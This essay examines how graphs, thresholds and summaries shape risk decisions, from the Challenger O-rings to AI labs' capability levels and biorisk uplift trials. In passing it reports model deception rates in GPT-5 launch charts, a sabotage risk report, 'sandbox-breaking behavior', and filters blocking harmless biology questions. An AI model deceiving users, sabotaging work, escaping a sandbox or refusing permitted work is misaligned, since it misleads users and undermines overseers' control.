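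### Tufte's graph and the 13% estimate

Tufte drew the graph he thought the engineers should have shown. Each dot is a flight, with temperature along the bottom and an index of O-ring damage up the side. The index is 11 for the 53°F flight and 4 for the 75°F flight. He also extended the temperature axis to include the forecast, which leaves an empty space between 53 and 29°F. The two graphs in Cherry's handout start at 50°F, so they don't include the forecast temperature under debate.

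Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley turned the record into a probability. They fitted a curve to the 23 flights for which there were data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

Here t is the temperature of the joint in °F, and p is the chance that a given one of the six primary O-rings in the joints erodes or lets gas past. At 60°F, p is about 14%, so on average 0.8 of the six rings would be affected. At 31°F (about −1°C), p is 82%, or about five of the six. A damaged primary ring does not destroy a shuttle by itself, so they also estimated the chances of the later steps that end with the back-up ring failing. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

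The estimate for 31°F assumes that the curve holds for 22 degrees below the coldest flight, where there were no data. The people who made it also knew how the launch had ended, and the same objection applies to Tufte. FlowingData's *A path for redesign as critique in visualization* (2015) quotes an argument that he knew both the answer and which variables mattered, and that most of his graph's visual effect comes from the single dot for the 53°F flight. The point about the dot is right for how bad the damage was. It is weaker for how often damage occurred, since the last row of the table leaves that flight out and still shows a difference between cold and warm flights.

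It is hard to accept Tufte's belief that with the right graph "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger" in such cold weather. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to calculating probabilities of failure, and quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

### What the engineers knew

Boisjoly co-wrote the fullest reply to Tufte. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) object that the engineers could not have drawn the graph because they did not have the data. They knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the others but received nothing. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough anyway. On the coldest flight, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the rings were still at 53°F after days of cold,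 according to a later calculation.

They also think Tufte plotted the wrong thing. His index combines several kinds of damage, but the engineers feared blow-by, which is hot gas passing a ring that has not sealed. A primary ring that seals and then erodes a little still works, whereas a ring too stiff to seal may let the gas burn through. Finally, they accuse him of mixing O-ring temperatures for two flights with air temperatures for the rest. This would matter, because using air temperature would move the worst flight from 53 to 64°F. However, the Commission and Dalal's group treat all the figures as joint temperatures, so this objection looks weaker than the first.

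The evidence about cold was also less clear in 1986 than it is in Tufte's graph. In a bench test, an O-ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Yet four full-size motors had fired on the ground with rings at 47 to 50°F, and the seals had held. The engineers had also seen the flights in date order, and each problem had seemed to have its own cause, such as a flaw in the putty that protected the rings or a change in the pressure of the leak test. Sorting the flights by temperature makes cold look like the obvious cause, but sorting them by date shows that problems became more frequent after the engineers raised the test pressure, a change they had expected to cause some damage.

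Robison and colleagues admit that the presentation could have been better. They say the engineers were arguing that nobody should fly so far outside the range of past experience, not trying to prove that cold caused the damage. Under normal rules that argument would have been enough, but NASA instead asked them to show that the launch would be unsafe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), published the year before Tufte's book. She argued that over several years engineers and managers had followed the rules in examining each new sign of damage and officially accepting it as a tolerable risk, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Under the same rules, an engineer's impression of black grease counted for little on the night before the launch, because NASA expected numbers. On this account, engineers with a better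 graph would still have had to argue against years of documents in which the joints were judged acceptable.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that in February 1985 an 18-page briefing, which said that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, became a one-page chart for NASA's top level. The chart described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Five days before the launch, an entry in NASA's tracking system recorded the O-ring problem as closed. Two managers testified that the entry was a mistake, but it kept the problem off the list for the final review.

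The Commission also concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. The two organisations could have collected the temperatures and drawn the full graph in 1985, when there was time to debate it. It is fairer to criticise them for not doing so than to blame a few engineers who could not draw the graph in an afternoon.

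### Bars that don't match their numbers

Researchers can test how a chart affects judgement by showing people the same numbers in different forms, which they cannot do for the Challenger decision. Brenda Yang and colleagues ran five such studies for *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (2021), asking people to rate the difference between two quantities in a bar chart. When the axis did not start at zero, 83.5% of participants judged the differences to be larger. A warning that explained the problem beforehand reduced the effect but did not remove it. Doctoral students in quantitative subjects were also susceptible, though slightly less so than humanities students when there was no warning.

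Michael Correll, Enrico Bertini and Steven Franconeri reached a similar result in *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2020). Cutting the axis made differences look larger in both line and bar charts, even when the cut was clearly marked. They suggest choosing the axis so that important differences look large and unimportant ones look small, rather than always starting at zero, because some small differences matter. A fever of 40°C is only 8% above a normal 37°C, and a nurse's chart that started at zero would almost hide it.

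OpenAI made a cruder mistake in its August 2025 launch video for its model GPT-5, which showed charts with bars of the wrong height. One chart compared scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, the bar for the older model o3, at 69.1%, was as tall as the bar for GPT-4o, at 30.8%. FlowingData noticed that a bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%. GPT-5's 74.9% therefore looked like a huge advance on o3, though it was only 5.8 points higher.

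A second chart showed how often the models deceived users about coding work. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% and o3's 47.4%, yet o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the bars had been right and GPT-5's label wrong. The first chart had the opposite fault, so viewers who trusted the bars were badly misled about coding skill, and those who read the labels were badly misled about deception.

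The corrected coding chart still needed a footnote, which disclosed that OpenAI had used 477 of the 500 tasks. Some observers suspected that it had dropped the others to beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. OpenAI said it had used the tasks it could validate on its own systems. The 23 omitted tasks could have determined which model scored higher, because GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% on the full set if it had failed them all and about 76.1% if it had passed them all.

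### Twenty per cent or twenty people

A graph of a small risk can alarm people more than the same figures in a sentence. Eric Stone, Frank Yates and Andrew Parker showed this in 1997 with products such as car tyres. With standard tyres, 30 drivers in five million would suffer a serious injury in a year, and with safer tyres 15 would. People were willing to pay more for the safer tyres when they saw the injuries as rows of stick figures or as bars than when they read the numbers.

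In 2003, Stone and other colleagues attributed the result to the graphs showing the people who were hurt but not the millions who weren't, so readers paid attention to one number being twice the other. If the bar for 30 injured drivers is one centimetre tall, a bar for all five million on the same scale would be about 1.7 kilometres tall. When the researchers used graphs that showed the whole group, the extra willingness to pay largely disappeared.

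The wording of a number can have a similar effect on professionals. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient from hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, and 21% of this group refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act, and 41% of this group refused. Follow-up studies suggested that the percentage made people think of one man who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while "20 out of every 100" made them imagine violent people.

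Both versions gave the same evidence with the same precision, so this is good support for the claim that the form of a result affects what people notice in it. It doesn't show which form is better. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people correctly solved 46% of problems about medical tests when given counts and 16% when given percentages, in the standard versions of the problems. Counts may therefore help readers calculate a risk and also make them more afraid of it. If a report uses percentages for one danger and counts for another, the difference in form can affect how readers compare the dangers.

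Aner Tal and Brian Wansink made a broader claim in *Blinded with Science* (2016), that any chart makes a statement more convincing because charts look scientific. About 60 people read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of colds from 87% to 47%, and half of them also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others.

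Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen could not reproduce this in four replications with 623 people in total, reported in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018). Adding the chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less. It seemed to help people understand slightly better how well the drug worked. The experiments on shortened axes and stick figures do not depend on charts having special authority, since they compare one way of presenting numbers with another. But critics have little evidence for saying that a report convinced people merely by including a chart.

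### A straight line or a steep curve

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic one, so on a logarithmic axis the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to 16. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it looks like a curve that seems to shoot up suddenly.

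METR's graph of time horizons, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, appears with both linear and logarithmic axes. The table shows how high METR's figures would sit on a 24-centimetre-tall chart with each axis. The linear axis runs from zero to 24 hours, and the logarithmic axis from one second to 24 hours.

| | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2 seconds | Less than 0.01 cm | 1.5 cm |
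| o3, 110 minutes | 1.8 cm | 18.6 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | 12 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Length of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.6 cm | 5.1 cm |

Someone arguing that AI has suddenly taken off would choose the linear chart in the first column, while someone arguing that progress is steady would choose the logarithmic chart in the second. The logarithmic chart is better for judging the rate of growth, and it is the only one on which the early models are visible. It also makes the uncertainty about the newest models look smaller, because it covers about a fifth of that chart but most of the linear one.

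Many people cannot read a logarithmic axis. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of Covid-19 deaths and asked which of two weeks had more deaths. With a linear axis, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with a logarithmic one. The effect on policy views is less certain. In a Canadian experiment the same year, Semra Sevi and colleagues found that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement.

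The way a chart shows uncertainty can mislead too. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman (2020) compared two kinds of error bar in charts of how well a treatment worked. One showed how precisely the researchers knew the average, and the other showed how much individual results varied. People who saw the first kind overestimated the treatment's effect and offered to pay more for it than people who saw the second. With enough trials, a team can know an average very precisely even though the next result is hard to predict.

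### Reading the time-horizon graph

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that investors and AI researchers study METR's graph closely. Optimists have used it to claim that machines with general human abilities are near, and people worried about AI have used it to claim that disaster is near. Company heads have changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article points out that the graph measures none of these things.

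The article makes two common misreadings. It introduces the measure by saying that people wanted to know how long an AI system could work before getting stuck, and it says the graph shows tasks that a system could complete "reliably". One of the method's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, had listed the first as a mistake. The hours measure how long the tasks take a person, and models usually finish much faster when they succeed. "Reliably" is also wrong, because the graph uses a 50% success rate and he says some jobs need 98% or more.

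He listed several other limits that the graph does not show. The tasks are mostly software and research. On tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, and he put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A doubled horizon does not mean twice as much automation, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. He also saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, although companies compete over such gaps.

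The Star quotes a harsher outside critic, the researcher Nathan Witkin, who thinks METR's method is "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". METR's author accepts many of the limits but defends the long-run trend, which errors in single figures hardly change. This is a good defence of the line through past data, but a weaker one of the dotted line into the future, where a small change in slope makes a large difference.

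On the original trend, the time horizon would double every six to seven months and reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. By April 2026 The Star was reporting a doubling every three to four months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which would have to double about five times to reach 167 hours. The horizon would reach that length in late 2028 if it doubled every seven months, and in the summer of 2027 if it doubled every four. Both dates depend on extending the trend line to tasks more than five times as long as any that METR had used.

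## Setting thresholds and assigning levels

A threshold divides a continuous quantity into a few categories with different consequences. The coupling company accepts a leak rate of up to 2%, and its engineers measured 1.25%, so the couplings are "acceptable". They would also have been acceptable at 1.99%, but 2.01% would have stopped the shipment, though nobody at a filling station could notice the difference between those two rates. The company needs a threshold because it has to decide whether to ship the couplings.

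Measuring couplings will not tell the managers where to put the line. Suppose an extra seal costs £1 and would prevent a leak that costs £50. The seal is worth buying if the chance of a leak is above 1 in 50, or 2%. In general, a safeguard is worth its cost when

p > C / L

where p is the chance of the harm, C is the cost of the safeguard and L is the loss it would prevent. If the leak could start a fire that costs £5,000, the line drops to 0.02%, and couplings that were acceptable no longer are. A threshold written as a bare percentage therefore includes a judgement about how bad the harm would be. The formula also explains why people who worry about catastrophes want to act on slight evidence.

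### Who has to prove what

The engineers estimate a leak rate of 1.25%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from below the 2% limit to above it. The whole interval would have to be below 2% to rule out an excessive rate, or above 2% to show one. The verdict therefore depends on how the company handles inconclusive evidence.

The default decision determines who has the burden of proof. If couplings ship unless somebody shows that they are dangerous, the fitters have it. Holding couplings until somebody shows that they are safe gives it to the engineers, who would have to test 149 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%. Before the Challenger launch, NASA put the burden of proof on the engineers who were worried about the cold.

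AI developers design different tests to show that a dangerous capability is absent and to show that it is present. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 calls these rule-out and rule-in evaluations. Testers treat a poor result on a rule-out evaluation as showing that the capability is absent. Similarly, someone who fails a basic arithmetic test for engineers cannot design a bridge, but passing it does not show that they can. A rule-in evaluation requires consistent success on demanding, realistic tasks. Anthropic used mostly rule-out evaluations, because rule-in ones are much harder to run and usually involve trials with people.

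A rule-out evaluation works only if the danger requires the skill it tests and the testers tried hard enough to get a good performance from the model. Once models pass it, testers can no longer use it to argue that the risk is low, and it wasn't designed to show that the risk is high.

### Seven tests and no formula

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under its May 2025 policy, a model required ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. ASL-4 concerned help to state programmes. Anthropic concentrated on biology and published thresholds for many of its tests, but kept some thresholds and results secret.

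| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4's result | Weight Anthropic gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | Close enough that Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 |
| Long conversations with biosecurity experts | None; the experts wrote a report | More risk at some steps, but critical errors remained | Added to concern, without a score |
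| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% | Added to concern |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it | Little, because the previous model had also passed |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33, or 52% | Limited, because human grading was unreliable |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three | None stated |
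| Creative biology, a test for ASL-4 | No clear threshold | 0.45, against 0.41 for the previous model | Weak evidence against a large advance |

No simple rule converts these rows into a level. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already crossed the threshold on the questions with images, but Anthropic released it at ASL-2, so crossing one threshold is not enough for ASL-3. A model doesn't have to cross all of them either, because Opus 4 did not and Anthropic still put it at ASL-3.

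The virology tasks also show how the burden of proof can shift between two models in one document. The smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic correctly described Sonnet 4 as below the rule-in threshold, but this test can rule something out only if a model scores below 50%. Anthropic relied on other evidence to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

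The scoring also varied, as the virology results count the best of five attempts while the creative biology result is an average. Opus 4 would have scored 0.81 on creative biology if Anthropic had taken the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic said it used the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. This argument is sensible, and readers can judge it only because Anthropic published both figures.

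The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, chose the level after one internal team wrote a report and another criticised it. Showing them the best score that any version of the model had reached during training was a cautious choice, but everyone involved worked for the company that wanted to sell the model.

### How much a ratio of 2.53 can support

The planning trial was the most direct test of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a tool than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

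The control group averaged 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported the ratio as 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores, since 63 divided by 25 is 2.52. This is below 2.8, the limit of acceptable risk, so Opus 4 would have passed if Anthropic had applied the threshold strictly. Anthropic instead judged the result too close to the limit. Every plan, whether written with or without Claude, contained critical failures.

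Opus 4 would have crossed the lower threshold if the people without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%, since the ratio would then have been 2.86. The upper threshold was five times the control group's score, or 125%, so if scores stop at 100%, even perfect plans could not have reached it. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. This is the same as the fivefold threshold if it means the gain as a share of the higher score, since (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the group with Claude would have needed to score 105%.

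Moving both averages by 13 points in opposite directions gives a range for the ratio from 50/38, or about 1.3, to 76/12, or about 6.3, which includes both thresholds. This range is crude because both averages are unlikely to be off by that much in opposite directions at once. A better calculation depends on what "±" means, which Anthropic did not explain in its account of the trial. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied, a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard error, which is about half the distance from the average to either end of that interval.

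An approximate 95% interval for the ratio comes from multiplying and dividing it by e^(1.96s), with

s = √[(a/A)² + (b/B)²]

where A and B are the two averages and a and b are their standard errors. With nine people in each group, the three meanings give these intervals:

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4, ratio 2.5 | Sonnet 4, ratio 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
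| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The approximation is rough for such small groups, but Opus 4's interval includes 2.8 in every row. The trial could not rule out an uplift above the acceptable limit, so Anthropic's caution was right on statistical grounds as well. The Sonnet 4 group averaged 42% ± 11%, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the bar for ASL-3. The trial supports that conclusion only if "±" is the standard deviation. With either of the other meanings, the trial alone could not rule out an uplift above the limit for Sonnet 4. Anthropic also acknowledged that this group had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable.

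### Whether the tests support the decision

Three weeks later, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an outside assessment by Ho and Berg (2025), *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They looked at what eight companies had published and concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3.

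These conclusions are consistent because they have different burdens of proof. The tests were too weak to show either that the danger was present or, for much the same reasons, that it was absent. Question-and-answer tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. Written plans do not test manual skill, or whether someone could get equipment without being noticed. Ho and Berg noted that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas a high score is highly ambiguous.

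Ho and Berg also objected to Anthropic calling the virology questions "saturated". Anthropic meant that models had passed the experts' average of 22.1%, but Ho and Berg pointed out that the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Evaluators could no longer use the test to rule anything out, but they could still use it to compare how much virology two models knew.

Ho and Berg's harshest criticism was of Anthropic's secrecy. Without the marking scheme for the planning trial, readers could not tell what 25% or 63% stood for, and Ho and Berg doubted that the need to hide dangerous information explained every omission. Publishing the range of possible scores, for instance, would not help anyone build a weapon. But Anthropic's figures are easy to criticise partly because it published them, and Ho and Berg found it more open than its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no specific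 risk thresholds for their tests. A 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists one trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for six other companies.

### From "cannot rule out" to a level

Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition put the burden of proof on anyone arguing for the lower safeguard level. Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It described applying the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

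The level led Anthropic to add software that checks requests and answers in real time and blocks a narrow class of content about weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, to make the model harder to steal. The software could also block harmless questions, so the uncertainty inconvenienced some biologists.

Later research did not settle the matter. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that lack of practical experience may protect the public less than sceptics think. A much larger laboratory trial also left the question open, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling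 Policy Version 3.0* (2026), partly because developers release stronger models before such long studies end.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence with cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in that category as a precaution. Its April 2025 framework also had a higher level, "Critical", for a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework required safeguards before release for High models and during development for Critical ones.

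On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first Critical model. It began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full cyber capabilities.

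These cases support the category claim, that institutions act on the category a representation assigns. Both companies imposed burdensome controls because of an assigned level, before they had shown that the danger was present. But the level did not decide whether the public got the model, and in Astra's case "Critical" did not mean "too dangerous to release".

A company that applied "cannot rule out" literally would put every model at the highest level, because nobody can rule out anything completely. To be usable, the rule needs a stated degree of confidence, and neither company published one with its decision.

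### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards for each. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's promise to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. In February 2026 it admitted that levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high.

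Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 2026, states its thresholds mainly in words. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic kept the old ASL-3 threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but changed others a few months after its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

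| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: help from the model | Significantly helps a threat actor, such as a team with experts and moderate resources | Can replace scarce specialists, of whom the world may have only hundreds |
| Novel weapons: scale of harm | Far beyond Covid-19 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| Automated AI research: doubled progress compared with what | The rate expected without much help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

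The first and third rows make the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so it is difficult to say whether Anthropic raised or lowered it overall. "Double the rate of progress" means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better methods together, the threshold is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Since July, AI could account for half of a company's progress without reaching the threshold, if progress from other sources had slowed enough to keep the total rate steady. Anthropic said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

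Anthropic had already struggled to rule out that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed its threshold for AI research. It ruled this out partly by surveying its own staff, and said that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

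Recent system cards accordingly give their verdicts in words. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as able to help with known types of weapon (level CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). The main reason given is that the model shares several weaknesses that had kept a slightly earlier model out of CB-2. On AI research, Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling of progress.

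Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on research problems with the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

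He disputed Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the AI research threshold of 2. Shortly before, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In 2025, Anthropic had chosen the higher level when an estimate of 2.53 fell just below a threshold of 2.8.

One possible reason is that the two numbers measure different things. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, and faster research does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. The burden of proof also changed. The 2025 rule required safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, whereas Anthropic considers the 2026 threshold for AI research met "if we determine" that AI has had the stated effect. An estimate of 1.9 with a range that reaches 3 would probably have triggered the safeguards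 in 2025, but it does not necessarily mean that the 2026 threshold has been met.

A developer can also change the consequences of a level without moving the threshold. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards on Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which may be true if the old filters stopped many harmless requests. But a reader who looked only at the levels would not know about the change.

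### Burning embers

Climate scientists have tried to show levels of danger without sharp lines. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a diagram that became known as "burning embers". It has five vertical bars beside a scale of global warming. Each bar stands for a reason for concern, such as extreme weather or damage to unique ecosystems, and its colour changes gradually from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises. The scientists decided where the colours should change by weighing the research together, because they had no formula for putting different kinds of damage, such as a dead coral reef and a flooded delta, on the same scale.

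The geographer Martin Mahony traced the diagram's history in *Climate Change and the Geographies of Objectivity* (2015). The IPCC left an updated version out of its 2007 report after objections that the shading was too subjective, and scientists published it in a journal two years later. The diagram returned in the 2014 report, with purple added for very high risk. Mahony treats the dispute as one about objectivity, in which supporters trusted experienced scientists' judgement and critics wanted a procedure that did not depend on who carried it out.

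The criticism was reasonable, because two groups of experts could read the same studies and put the red in different places. The IPCC later collected experts' judgements more formally and stated its confidence in each change of colour. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming raised the assessed risk in four of the five bars. Readers have to check the text to learn how much of such a change comes from new evidence and how much from a different group of authors.

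Unlike a threshold, a gradient does not suggest that the danger jumps at an exact temperature. If Anthropic had drawn its planning trial in this way, the bar would have been white up to a ratio of 2.8 and then darkened to red at 5. The error bar for Opus 4, from 1.4 to 4.4, would have run from the white well into the darker shades, and readers would have seen at once why the company hesitated. But a rule for applying safeguards needs an exact cutoff, which a gradient does not provide. The embers could inform governments that wanted a climate target, but those governments had to choose 1.5 or 2°C themselves.

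### Fixed lines or case-by-case judgement

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that people can set it before they know the result. A manager who wants to ship cannot then see a leak rate of 2.3% and decide that it is acceptable. Outsiders can compare the result with the threshold, and staff can prepare the safeguards in advance. Anthropic says the prospect of ASL-3 under its early policy pushed it to build better filters.

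Fixed thresholds fail when the test is a poor measure of the danger. Anthropic said it dropped tests fixed in advance for this reason, since they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. The Opus 4 trial illustrates the first problem. Applying the 2.8 threshold mechanically would have meant judging the risk acceptable on the basis of a few small groups and a marking scheme that readers have never seen.

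Case-by-case judgement can take account of such weaknesses, and of evidence that has no score, such as the experts' unease after three days of conversations with the model. But nobody outside the developer can tell what result would have changed the verdict. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would like independent bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the people making these judgements are mostly those who gain from a release.

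Numerical thresholds and judgement combine best when a company can freely use its judgement only to set a stricter level. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it set a stricter level than it had to under its numerical threshold, and outsiders have little reason to distrust a decision that makes a company's own product harder to sell. A decision to set a looser level deserves more suspicion, so it should need the agreement of somebody who doesn't stand to gain from it.

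The coupling company could write such a rule. It would ship the couplings everywhere if the whole confidence interval is below 2%, and hold them all if the whole interval is above 2%. If the interval includes 2%, it would ship only to warm regions and test more couplings in the cold. Any engineer could ask for a stricter verdict on other grounds, such as the fitters' trouble with their gloves. An engineer from outside the company must sign any looser verdict and give reasons in writing.

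## Summarising the result for people who decide

Even if the coupling engineers follow their threshold rule exactly, the managers who decide on the shipment may read only "Leakage risk is low". March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1993, first published 1958), use the term uncertainty absorption for what happens when people draw an inference from evidence and pass on the inference without the evidence. The engineers knew that one failure in 80 gave only a rough estimate of the true rate, but managers who read only that sentence would not learn of the uncertainty.

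March and Simon thought organisations need uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their conclusions instead of the evidence behind them, because nobody has time to re-examine every measurement. This gives influence to the person who writes the first summary, since everyone higher up builds on it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a space shuttle in 2003, found that people simplify information further at each level of a hierarchy, and that weak warnings can be lost as a result.

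### Estimating accidents that had not happened

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how dangerous the country's nuclear power stations were. No US commercial reactor had released much radioactivity, so the researchers had no accidents to count. Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the commission, worried about starting "till we really know how", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

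Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have caused the failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The core then melts by this route once in 100,000 years. The team examined thousands of routes and estimated one melted core for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a melted core each year.

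Multiplying probabilities in this way works only if the failures are independent. If a reactor needs just one of two pumps, and each fails one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood, both fail about one time in 1,000. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burnt the cables of several safety systems at once, and the staff kept the fuel cool by improvising. Shared causes like this fire make accidents more likely and human ingenuity makes them less likely, but both are hard to include in a fault tree.

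### Reactors beside meteorites

The study's 12-page executive summary compared reactors with other hazards in charts. Each curve showed, on logarithmic axes, how often a hazard would kill at least a given number of people. The curve for 100 reactors lay far below those for fires, explosions and air crashes, and close to the one for meteorites. Other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The writers said they had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, but few readers would conclude from those curves that it was unacceptable.

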